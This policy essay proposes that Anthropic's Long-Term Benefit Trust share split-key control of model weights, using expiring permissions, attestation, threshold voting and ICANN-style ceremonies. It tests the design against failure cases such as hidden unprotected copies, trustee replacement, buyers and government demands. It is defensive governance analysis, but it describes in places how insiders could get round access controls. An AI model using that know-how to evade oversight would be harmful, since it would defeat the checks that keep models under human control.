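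| Removing safeguards | Machines get the data key only while they run approved software, which includes the safeguards | Each change that weakens them |
| Serving customers | Machines renew their access under a standing permission | In advance |
| Urgent security repairs | A narrow emergency permission | In advance |

The lock on exports works only if nobody can send the weights out over the network. Thiergart and colleagues would physically limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and would require larger transfers to travel on encrypted disks. At 10 megabits per second, a 2-terabyte model would take more than 18 days to leave, even if nothing else used the connection. Anthropic already had a preliminary version of such limits in 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*.

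Encryption alone can't prevent the removal of safeguards, because that is a change to software. With remote attestation, if an engineer switches off the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, the machine no longer matches the approved version and its next request for the data key fails. The trust's technical staff would have to review software updates, and a busy company issues many. They could review only the parts that contain safeguards, logging and access controls, provided the rest of the software can't change those parts.

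Fine-tuning is the hardest action to define because engineers at an AI company adjust models constantly. The trustees could approve a month-long programme that names a team, a group of machines, a maximum amount of computing and the kinds of training data. Anything outside the programme would need a separate request. A limit on computing isn't enough by itself, since a small run may be enough to teach a model to favour particular people.

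Fine-tuning also produces a new set of weights. The machines have to encrypt these under the same rules before saving them, or the first approved run would create a copy that the trust doesn't control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt weights automatically during training. An oversight body, or several parties jointly, would decide whether to release the decryption key. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) suggests chips that require any weights leaving them to be encrypted. Companies can't yet rely on either design, so for now they would have to enforce the rule in software.

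### Approval for every use, or permission that expires

Approval for every use is practical for a short, well-defined job. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model with confidential biology questions. The nonprofit OpenMined put the model and the questions on a protected machine where neither party could see the other's secrets, and each could approve or refuse every computation. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. The system would need scaling up for the largest models, but the trial shows that a company and an outside body can jointly control how a model runs.

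Serving customers is different because servers need the data key too often for any group of trustees to answer each request. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers, and each restarts once a month and needs the key again when it does. That is about 333 requests a day, or one every four minutes. Trustees who tried to answer them all would soon be approving them without reading them.

The alternative is a standing permission that lets approved machines run an approved model until a set date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly recommends that employees have access to weights only for as long as they need it. When the permission expires, the machines have to erase the data key and the unencrypted weights from memory.

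Letting permission expire is safer than relying on a stop command. The company runs the network and could block a command, but it can't forge the trust's renewal. It might try to replay an old renewal or set a machine's clock back. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a defence against replay in which each chip generates a fresh random number and accepts only a licence that contains it. The proposal would put thousands of these checks into every chip, so that disabling one wouldn't be enough. A less secure version could run in the hardware security modules that companies already buy.

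The trust could run a small server that renews existing permissions every hour until the trustees stop it, so they don't have to renew each one by hand. If each permission lasts three days, the trust has three days to repair a broken server before the model shuts down, but the company can also keep using the model for up to three days after the trustees stop the renewals. The server should be able to renew permissions but not grant new ones, so a hacker who took it over couldn't approve an export.

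How long a permission lasts should depend on the model. Thirty days would be reasonable for a public model, because hospitals and other customers may depend on it. One day would suit an unreleased model better, because that is the model a small group inside the company could do the most harm with. It has no customers, so an accidental shutdown would only delay some research.

### When one share amounts to a veto

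In a k-of-n scheme, blocking a request takes n − k + 1 refusals, or three in a 3-of-5 scheme. If the LTBT held one of the five shares and the other four keyholders approved a request, the model would unlock even if the trustees unanimously refused.

The trust has a veto only if its approval is required. The simplest way to ensure this is a 2-of-2 arrangement between the company and the trust, in which each side decides internally how to give its approval. Neither side can then unlock the weights to run the model without the other. An assessor told that a trust "holds a share" of the key should ask whether the other holders have enough shares to unlock the weights without it.

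### One device for the trust, or one for each trustee

The trust could keep a single device and use it after an internal vote. One device costs little, and a change of trustees doesn't affect it. But the device would work whether or not a vote took place, so whoever keeps it, perhaps the trust's secretary, could approve a request alone. An attacker would need to bribe or threaten only that person. A fire or a forgotten PIN could also leave the trust unable to approve anything.

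Giving each trustee a device makes the voting rule part of the cryptography. With a 3-of-5 threshold, nobody can use the trust's approval until three trustees have personally agreed, and the trust can lose two devices and still act. The main drawback is that an empty seat makes a quorum harder to reach. If each trustee answers an urgent request in time with probability 0.95, the chance of getting at least three answers is:

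| Sitting trustees | Chance of reaching three |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.6% |
| 3 | 85.7% |
| 2 | Impossible |

With one seat vacant, as now, about one urgent request in 70 would fail because too few trustees answered. With two vacant, about one in seven would. It is better to fill an empty seat temporarily with an alternate than to lower the threshold to two until the seat is filled. Lowering the threshold would also solve the problem, but it would give the company a reason to welcome vacancies.

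Separate devices are the better choice for the LTBT if the trust has alternates and a quick way to issue new devices. If it has neither, a single device that takes two people to operate would be an acceptable start.

### How many keyholders and what threshold

A higher threshold makes the key harder to steal but increases the risk of losing access to it. The next table uses two illustrative probabilities: 0.1 that an attacker captures any given keyholder, by bribery, threats or theft, and 0.95 that any given keyholder is reachable.

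| Scheme | Attacker captures enough holders | Enough holders are reachable | Lost shares it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 99.3% | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 85.7% | 0 |
| 3-of-4 | 0.37% | 98.6% | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 97.7% | 1 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.02% | 99.6% | 2 |

For 3-of-5, the chance of capture adds up the cases in which the attacker gets exactly three, four or five holders:

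(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three or four people from five.

The calculation assumes that capturing one keyholder doesn't make the next one easier to capture. But a single court order could reach every keyholder in the same country, and a single flaw could affect every token from the same manufacturer. If there is also a 2% chance of an event that compromises all five, the total risk for 3-of-5 rises from 0.86% to about 2.8%. Adding similar keyholders wouldn't reduce that 2%, so it is worth choosing people who live in different places, use different equipment and have different employers.

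A sensible internal threshold for the trustees is 3-of-5. A 4-of-5 threshold would be more secure, but after a single vacancy it would require all four remaining trustees, who are all available only 81% of the time.

### Counting the shares that founders control

Insiders who already hold two shares in a 3-of-5 scheme need only one more from the other three holders. They fail only if all three of those holders resist, so they succeed with probability 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

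| Shares insiders control in a 3-of-5 scheme | Chance they reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 100% |

A share counts as held by insiders if insiders can replace its holder, however honest that holder is. Suppose the head of security holds a share and refuses to use it. The chief executive can dismiss her and appoint someone else, who receives a new share. If each new appointee has an even chance of refusing, the probability that at least one of four will agree is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The same problem arises if the share is held by a storage firm that the company can dismiss at short notice.

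In one possible arrangement, Anthropic's head of security, its general counsel, the LTBT, a university and an auditing firm each hold one of five key shares. The founders can replace the first two holders, so an assessor should start from 27%. If the founders can also override the trust, they control three shares and don't need anyone else.

An override that needs an employee vote would still be slow and hard to hide, so the trust's share could stop a small group from secretly running a model over a weekend. It couldn't reliably stop founders who had the staff's open support and a few months to organise. An assessor should calculate the risk separately for these two cases.

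The compulsory 2-of-2 design is much stronger against the secret group. Insiders control the company's approval, so they must also capture three of the five trustees. Their chance of doing so is 0.86%, not 27%. Adding independent bodies would help against an override. Suppose the trust is the only outside party and the founders have a 30% chance of overriding it. Requiring approval from any two of three outside bodies would cut the founders' chance of success to 6.4%, if they have a 10% chance of overriding each of the other two. The trust would lose its veto, however, since the other two bodies could approve without it.

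### Existing controls rely on insiders

AI companies already use two-person approval for weights, but colleagues approve each other's requests. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended in 2023 that nobody have permanent access to critical systems and that employees ask a coworker for temporary access. By May 2025 the company had automated this process for model weights. Anthropic reported that an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that access then expires automatically.

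This is useful against a thief who steals one employee's password, but it wasn't meant to stop the people a mission trust would worry about. The same document placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the standard's scope, defining them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic has since set broader goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI models.

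The draft level 5 standard also requires two people to authorise operations on weights, and it lists split keys as one way to enforce this. At least one of the two must hold the highest clearance in a scheme the company runs itself. The company's leaders could presumably choose both people.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warned in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that a few leaders with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. They recommended safeguards that also apply to a company's own leaders. Requiring approval from outside the company is one way to provide them, because a chief executive can order two employees, but not a trustee, to approve a request.

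A key protects only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), an update of the 2024 framework, covers the methods and know-how behind AI systems and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Someone can pass on this knowledge in a short conversation, so no keyholder can control who has it. Insiders with that knowledge and enough computing power could train a similar model from scratch, though this would take longer and be easier to notice than using the original.

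### How ICANN protects the internet's root key

Computers use the domain name system to turn a name such as example.org into a numerical address. Digital signatures let them check that the address is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts with a single root key. ICANN stores that key in hardware security modules at sites in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

IANA, the part of ICANN's organisation that manages the root key, sets out the rules in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* gives the numbers of people.

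| Role | Number of people | Number needed | What each one holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer | 14, seven per site | 3 at one site | A metal key to a box that contains their smartcard |
| Recovery share holder | 7 | 5 | One share of the key that decrypts the backups |
| Backup representative | 12 | None | Nothing until appointed |

These people come from more than 20 countries, and none of them are allowed to be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, which publishes the system's top-level directory, the root zone. The company whose conduct they check therefore can't fill their seats with its own staff.

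At least nine people have to meet at one of the sites to sign anything. Two employees each open a different safe, and neither may know the other's combination. Each crypto officer then opens a box using their own metal key and a second one that the ceremony's administrator keeps. The officers' smartcards activate the module, the participants check that the request is genuine, and the module signs it. Everyone follows a written script while witnesses watch, and the equipment goes back into sealed bags before the participants leave.

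The officers never take their smartcards home. A retiring officer hands over the metal key and ICANN changes the lock, so there is no secret for the officer to keep or copy. The same arrangement would work well for a trustee who leaves to work for the company. It also prevents three corrupt officers from using the root key without help from the staff, which makes the fairly low 3-of-7 threshold less risky.

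Having seven officers per site also allows for people who can't always travel. If each can attend 70% of the time, at least three of seven will be available 97% of the time, compared with 84% for at least three of five. Four officers came to the April 2025 ceremony, one more than required, according to LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*.

ICANN also uses standing permission. At each ceremony, it signs the working keys that Verisign will use for about 90 days, in nine slots of ten days. Verisign can then publish the root zone every day without calling the officers. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 61 numbered ceremonies from June 2010 to April 2026, usually four a year.

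During the pandemic, the ceremonies of April 2020 and February 2021 each signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three. This kept the internet running when travel was difficult, but the officers had then approved nine months of operation in advance. A trust could face a similar request during a crisis, so it should decide beforehand the longest permission it will ever grant.

ICANN's system is a better model for holding a key than for deciding when to use it. The officers mainly confirm that a predictable procedure was followed correctly, and they have weeks to arrange travel. Trustees would have to judge whether a new and perhaps secret plan was safe, sometimes within hours.

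### Tokens, alternates and lost shares

Each trustee needs a hardware token that creates signatures without revealing its signing key. The token should have its own screen that shows the model, machines, action and end date for each request, because a trustee who reads the request only on a company laptop has to trust that laptop. Each trustee should also keep a spare token in a bank's safe deposit box.

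Trustees would have to carry these tokens to answer quickly, unlike ICANN's officers, who don't have to carry their smartcards. The trust could require a meeting at a secure site for exports and changes to the list of keyholders, and let trustees use the tokens for requests that can't wait.

Turnover is a harder problem for the LTBT than for ICANN. Nineteen people have left ICANN's 21 seats since 2010, or about one seat in 18 each year. Five trustees have left the LTBT since 2023, or almost one seat in three each year. The LTBT's agreement with Anthropic should require the module to reject a departing trustee's token as soon as the resignation takes effect, and to accept an alternate's token the same day. The trustees should control the list of accepted tokens, with an outside witness for each change, because Anthropic's staff could add their own tokens if they controlled it.

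Losing one key share can be serious if the threshold requires every share. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many leading cryptographers, held an online election that needed all three trustees to decrypt the result. One trustee permanently lost his key (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Nobody could compute the outcome, so the association had to run the election again (IACR, 2025). Turner reported that it then adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures.

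If each keyholder has an independent 2% chance of losing a share in a given year, a 3-of-3 scheme has a 5.9% chance of failing that year and a 2-of-3 scheme has a 0.12% chance. An association can repeat a vote, but a company that permanently lost a model would have to spend a great deal of money to train it again.

The trust therefore needs a recovery route that doesn't become a second way to unlock the model. ICANN's 5-of-7 scheme for backups is a good pattern. The recovery holders have no part in daily decisions, and the high threshold makes a conspiracy difficult. The founders must not be able to replace these holders, or they would effectively control the recovery shares too.

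IANA requires each recovery holder to prove once a year that they still have their share, and recommends that they name an emergency contact. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher and one of the seven holders, died in April 2021. A revision that September added steps for a holder who can no longer be reached. If someone returns a share in packaging that might have been opened, ICANN should treat the share as compromised. A trust should adopt the same rule. After any doubtful case, it should issue new shares to all holders and destroy the old encrypted data key at the same time.

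### Emergencies

Many emergencies don't require the trust's approval. The company can always shut a model down, cancel an employee's access or move encrypted weights away from a threatened data centre. The trustees need to act only when someone wants to decrypt the weights at the new location.

Urgent repairs are harder. If attackers are using a flaw in the software that serves a model, engineers may have to replace that software within an hour, and the new version won't match the approved one. The trustees could give the company a sealed emergency permission in advance, with these limits:

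- It works once and lasts 24 hours.
- It covers only machines that already have permission to run the model.
- It allows a change to the serving software but no training, export or removal of safeguards.
- Using it immediately alerts every trustee, the trust's technical staff and the outside enforcer, if the trust has one.

A dishonest insider could still invent an emergency, and the hardware can't always distinguish a repair from a disguised attack. The limits would give the insider one day on existing machines, with everyone watching. If the company uses the emergency permission more than once or twice a year, the normal procedure is probably too slow.

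The keyholders' equipment can also fail. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a ceremony for four days because a safe wouldn't open. The delay did no harm because each ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the new signatures are needed. A trust should likewise renew long permissions well before they expire.

### Logs and rehearsals

The module should record every request, approval, refusal and use of the emergency permission. The trust needs its own copy of this log that the company can't edit. Each entry should include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that deleting an entry leaves a visible break. The trust's technical staff can then compare the log with the machines' reports of what they are running.

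In October 2026, Anthropic said it had a prototype that runs on its live systems and checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. If the trust's staff could run that check themselves, they could confirm that customers are using the model the trustees approved. The check wouldn't reveal a hidden copy running elsewhere.

The trustees can also get outside help. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the LTBT request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief the trust regularly. The trust could ask for the same rights over reviews of the key system.

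Regular rehearsals would replace the assumed 95% availability with a measured figure. One unannounced call a month to five trustees would give 60 results a year, and three missed calls would mean 95% availability. The calls should come at night, at weekends and during holidays, because people are easiest to reach during office hours. If several trustees miss the same call, the chance of reaching three is lower than the figure in the table.

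Once a year, the recovery holders should rebuild a test key from their shares. The company and the trust should also rehearse a refusal, in which the trustees let the permission for a small test model expire and their technical staff check that every machine running it stops. If one keeps running, the trust will have found a fault, or an extra copy of the data key, before a real refusal.

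## Test the arrangement against the ways it can fail

A trust that shares control of a key is most useful when somebody wants to move a model's weights, because the company then has to ask the trustees. It is least useful against copies that the key never protected and requests that omit facts that would lead the trustees to refuse. The five cases below assume the stronger design, in which the company and the trust must both approve, and the trust's approval requires three of its five trustees. The first three are hypothetical, and the last two build on events of 2026.

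### Case 1: a copy the key doesn't cover

Suppose the shared key protects every model Anthropic has released. A few founders want to use a stronger, unreleased model for a private purpose and expect the trustees to refuse, so they don't ask. The company finished training the model last week and hasn't put it under the shared key yet, or somebody kept a copy from before the arrangement began. The founders can then use the model without the trustees' share of the key, and the trustees don't hear about it.

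This is probably the most serious of the five cases, because it can happen even when every part of the key system works perfectly. It is also most tempting when a model is new. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic can already be using a model internally while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

The trustees have their best chance to prevent misuse before the model exists. If a large training run needs their approval to start, and the training machines encrypt everything they save from the first day, there is never an unprotected version to misuse. Once an unprotected version exists, the trustees can act only if they find out about it.

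An assessor can look for the problem by checking dates. Each model should have come under the shared key on or before the date employees could first use it. Outsiders can get such dates. Brinsa reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, learned from Anthropic when an unreleased model had become available to most employees, even though METR had not tried the model itself.

Unexplained computing is another sign. If a company has 100,000 chips and approved jobs account for 97% of their use, the other 3% is equivalent to 3,000 chips running all day, enough for a substantial training run. Records accurate to 0.1% would leave only 100 chips unexplained. A few people might still run one copy of a model on those, so this check is much better at detecting secret training than a weekend of private use.

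Before the arrangement takes effect, the company should list every copy of every capable model, including backups, unfinished versions and copies at cloud providers, then either destroy each one or encrypt it under the new key. A named officer should sign the list. From then on, the same key should also cover fine-tuned versions of a protected model and models trained to imitate one. The trust's technical staff would compare the list with storage and computing records. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted a roughly comparable inspection when they took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks of AI agents that developers use internally.

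An inventory can't prove that no hidden copy exists, but it can increase the number of people who would have to keep quiet about one. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of telling the trustees, the trustees have a 14% chance of learning a secret shared by three people and a 64% chance of learning one shared by 20. Staff therefore need a private way to reach the trustees, and the company's confidentiality agreements have to allow them to use it.

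### Case 2: the trust changes while a request is waiting

Suppose Anthropic asks on Monday to retrain an unreleased model with weaker safeguards, and the trustees refuse on Thursday. The following week the founders propose replacing the trustees, and the employees, worried about a competitor, vote in favour. The new trustees approve the original request on their first day.

Everyone in this story may have followed the rules, since the founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust. The trustees can't prevent the vote, but if the agreement provides for it, they can delay its effect on the key, because new trustees can't approve anything until the security module accepts their tokens. The outside witness who confirms changes to the list of tokens should have to wait 90 days before confirming a contested replacement. The founders could still win, but the public, the staff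 and perhaps a judge would have time to react first.

Some further rules would make the delay work:

- A proposal to change the trust cancels all pending requests, and the company can't resubmit them until the new trustees' tokens are active.
- The new trustees receive the old trustees' files, including their reasons for refusing.
- Permissions for models that customers already use renew automatically during the dispute, on unchanged terms.

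The last rule protects customers from both the trustees and the founders. Without it, the trustees could threaten to let Claude go offline unless the founders backed down, and the founders could win the employee vote by warning that the trustees were about to let that happen.

The delay would apply even when the company used an override to remove trustees who had taken a bribe or stopped answering. The company would then have to wait three months for any new approval. That seems tolerable, because it could keep serving customers and making emergency repairs in the meantime.

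To detect this, an assessor should compare the dates of every refused or pending request with those of proposed changes to the trust, trustees' departures and large issues of Class E stock. The same thing can happen without a vote, if an executive mentions to a trustee that the founders have counted the votes and she changes her mind. If each trustee writes down a first view before talking to the company, the minutes will at least show the change.

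### Case 3: an investor or buyer wants the model

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter was so far above the company's estimated value that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him. A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to refuse such an offer, but they are also free to accept it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the same reporter that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

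While the founders hold the Class F share, pressure is more likely to come from a creditor than from a hostile bidder. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its funds on hand, before the stock offering, at $131 billion. Suppose revenue falls and Anthropic can't pay a cloud provider the $10 billion it owes. The provider offers to cancel the debt in return for a full copy of the latest model and the right to modify it. The executives agree and the board approves.

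A key share adds more here than in any of the other cases. The trust's existing right to advance notice, which loops described, would give the trustees some time to find directors willing to object. With a key share, they could refuse to let the copy leave. The provider would then have to accept money, stock or ordinary access through Anthropic's servers.

Buying the whole company would get around that refusal. The weights would stay on the same machines, so nobody would need permission to export them, and the buyer would employ the people who run them. Every permission to run the company's models should therefore expire 30 days after a change of control unless the trustees renew it. The agreement should also treat a loan of the weights, a licence to hold a copy and a transfer to a subsidiary as exports.

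Bankruptcy is harder to plan for. An American court can let a bankrupt company abandon many of its contracts and sell its assets, so a buyer might acquire the encrypted weights without taking on any duty to the trust. The buyer would still need the key, and would probably ask the judge to order the trustees to release it. The trust should have a lawyer ready to argue that the buyer must accept the same restrictions as the original company.

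A financing or cloud contract is a warning sign if it mentions the weights as loan collateral, as something a third party holds in escrow, or as compensation for a missed payment. An assessor needs to read the full contracts, not the redacted public copies. If the company won't allow that, the next best evidence is a signed statement that none of the contracts contains such a clause. To fix the problem, the company can write the trust's right of refusal into these contracts from the start, so that no lender can later claim it was relying on getting the model.

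### Case 4: a government wants access, or wants the keyholders gone

The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain in 2026 after Anthropic refused to relax contract terms against using it for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The government was concerned about influence over the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes a court filing warning that the company could manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems.

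The courts have disagreed about the government's actions. In April, an appeals panel refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the judges didn't want to manage "how, and through whom" the department obtained vital AI technology during a war. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled a parallel designation unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which didn't suggest that it genuinely feared sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). On September 25, the appeals court upheld the exclusion 2–1. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

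The majority's reasoning in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) matters for any outside keyholder. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over Claude could be a security risk. It pointed out that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The law it applied covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system's operation or maintenance to "deny" or "disrupt" its use.

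A trustee who can let a permission expire comes close to fitting that description. The trust's lawyers could answer that refusing a new use isn't manipulation, and that the law's list of threats begins with sabotage and malicious functions. But *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk, so the trust can't count on a narrow reading.

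Expiring permissions could also damage Anthropic's defence. The Pentagon argued that the company might "pull the plug at any time", and Anthropic replied that it had no way to control its models after deployment, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If the military's copy needed the trustees' renewal every 30 days, that reply would no longer be true.

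Suppose a government department offers Anthropic a large contract, provided that the department gets its own copy of a model on classified machines and no outside body can switch that copy off. The executives ask the trustees to approve the copy and give up any right to renew it. The trustees can refuse the export, but they can't stop the government from taking its business elsewhere, telling its contractors to avoid Claude, or going to court for an order. Anthropic's staff may blame them for all three.

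The best fix is for the trustees to make one careful decision before the copy leaves. They could approve a particular model on particular machines for the full contract, with limits on retraining and no right to withdraw the approval early. They should treat that approval as irreversible, and refuse it if they could not accept the worst likely use. A guaranteed term might also help in court. Before excluding a supplier, an agency head has to find that "less intrusive measures" aren't reasonably available, and a guarantee against interruption would be an obvious one. Appointing some US trustees with security clearances might be another.

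This solution gives up much of the trust's control over the military copy. No design can guarantee a customer uninterrupted use and also let trustees interrupt it, so the trust has to choose one or the other for each contract.

An assessor should check government contracts for a promise of uninterrupted service, the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard, and objections to particular keyholders. The assessor should also ask whether government customers knew about the trust's share before they signed, because a customer who discovers it during a crisis is much more likely to call it a threat.

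### Case 5: the trustees approve on the company's evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. One of its subjects was how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The accounts available to different readers were not the same:

| Account | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private version | Best estimate just under 2 and probably too high, though a figure above 2 was plausible |
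| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's judgment for October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

The figures come from Brinsa. A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided AI is a plausible cause.

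METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have described the speed-up more informatively than "less than two". The next day, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

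Suppose the trustees had held a key share in August, under a rule that training runs need extra safeguards once the speed-up reaches two, and Anthropic had asked them to approve a month of training based on the public report. They would have read that the figure was below two and approved the run without the safeguards. If they had read the private version, they would have known that the figure was too uncertain to tell whether it was above or below two. This could have happened without anyone lying to them, because even an accurate best estimate just under two is a poor basis for a yes-or-no decision when the uncertainty extends well above two.

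It isn't public which version the real trustees read. They have had a right to regular briefings since April, so they may well have known more than the public did.

Sometimes the company doesn't know the facts either. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests. A trustee who asked about the classifier during those months might have received a confident, sincere and wrong answer.

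Outside reviewers can correct some of this, depending on their terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. But METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticised the February risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

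Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could help other labs go faster. That is a fair reason to keep evidence from competitors, but not from trustees who have promised confidentiality. McCandlish is also one of the seven co-founders behind the Class F share, so someone with a large role in the company's evidence belongs to the group that a key share is meant to restrain.

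The trustees can stop a badly informed approval before they vote by declining to decide on a file that only the company has written. An assessor can read the last ten approval files, count the documents that came from anyone else, and check whether the trustees ever asked for more evidence, added a condition or said no. Ten approvals in a row may only mean that the company made ten sensible requests, but it is a bad sign if the trustees never asked a question.

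METR's work at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, about 11 weeks, and no training request can wait that long. The trust therefore needs to pay a reviewer who has continuous access and whom Anthropic can't dismiss. Anthropic could still redact the public versions of the reviewer's reports, but the trustees would read them in full. Like METR, the reviewer should have the right to disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether the redacted material mattered to the conclusions.

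The trust should also test itself. A few times a year, its staff could send the trustees a made-up request that contains a false statement or omits an important fact. If the trustees approve it, they are probably missing real problems too.

### Are the trustees an unaccountable power?

All five repairs give the trustees more power, which raises the opposite objection, that they would have too much. Five people who choose their own successors and answer to no voters could hold back a technology that many people want. Even trustees who sincerely want to protect humanity can be wrong, and their refusals could do harm, for example by delaying a model that finds security flaws faster than attackers do. Anthropic called the trust an independent body when the trustees chose Ben Bernanke, but since the trust also chooses its own members, it is independent of everyone else as well as the company.

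The trust's share offers some protection because it can block a use of the model but can never unlock the model by itself. The trustees can't run, copy or sell the model, so they can't use it to gain power over other people as insiders with sole access could. But they could still abuse the power to block by refusing everything until Anthropic gave them what they wanted. The agreement can forbid this and make the most damaging refusal, shutting down a model that customers already use, harder than the others. A shutdown could take four votes instead of three, and service could resume after a week unless the outside enforcer agrees that the shutdown is justified.

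The trust could also publish the general nature of the request, the vote and the trustees' reasons within 30 days of each refusal or major approval, delaying any details that would help an attacker. These reasons may lack detail. Brinsa quotes METR's remark that the redactions in its own assessment left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". But over several years, even brief reasons would show if the trust approved everything or if its refusals tended to benefit a trustee's friends.

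Outsiders could also appoint some of the trustees. A national science academy and a panel of retired judges might choose one each. With a threshold of three out of five, those two trustees couldn't approve or block a request by themselves, but they would see every request and could object publicly if the other three were trading favours. If outsiders chose three of the five, their appointees would control the trust's decisions, and the appointing bodies would become the new targets for pressure. Letting elected officials appoint trustees could give the trust some democratic backing, but in case 4 the government is the party making the demand, so it shouldn't choose enough trustees to approve its own request.

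The founders' power to overrule the trust makes the trustees accountable, but to the people they are supposed to check. An outside enforcer and outside appointments are better ways to deal with a bad trustee.

Without the trustees, the decision would belong to a company whose seven founders control the general vote, and the public didn't elect them either. Requiring both the trustees and the company to agree makes secret misuse harder and deadlock more likely. Deadlock does the most harm when a request is urgent or when many people already depend on the model. The objection is therefore a good argument for keeping the list of uses that need approval short, but a weaker one for giving the trustees no say.

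### The assessor's checklist

Four failures should stop the arrangement from starting, or suspend reliance on it until they are fixed: an incomplete inventory, an unknown override threshold, a test model that keeps running after its permission expires, and trustees' approval of an invented request. The company and the trust can fix the other failures while the arrangement operates. The numbers are suggested starting points. The assessor should repeat the checks every year and after any change to the trust agreement.

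**Documents to request**

| Document | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Charter, trust agreement and any side letters, in the versions now in force | They let the trust hold a share and refuse to use it, and they give the exact votes needed to override the trust |
| Inventory of model weights | It covers every capable model, no model reached employees before it came under the key, and a named officer has signed it |
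| Computing records for the last three months | Named jobs account for at least 99.9% of chip use |
| Full financing and cloud contracts | None promises anyone a copy of the weights or uses them as security for a debt |
| Government contracts | Each customer knew about the trust's share before signing, and the contract makes clear whether its access can expire |
| The last ten approval files | Each contains evidence from someone outside the company, and the trustees' questions are on record |
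| The outside reviewer's contract | Anthropic can't dismiss the reviewer or edit what the trustees read |
| Trustees' disclosures | Each trustee has updated them within three months, including any donations from Anthropic or its founders and any talks about a job there |
| Timeline of requests and changes to the trust | Nobody replaced a trustee or changed the rules while a disputed request was pending, or the 90-day delay applied |

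**Drills to run**

| Drill | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Call all the trustees without warning, once a month, mostly at night or on holidays | At least three answer within an hour every time |
| Let the permission for a small test model expire | Every machine running it stops on time |
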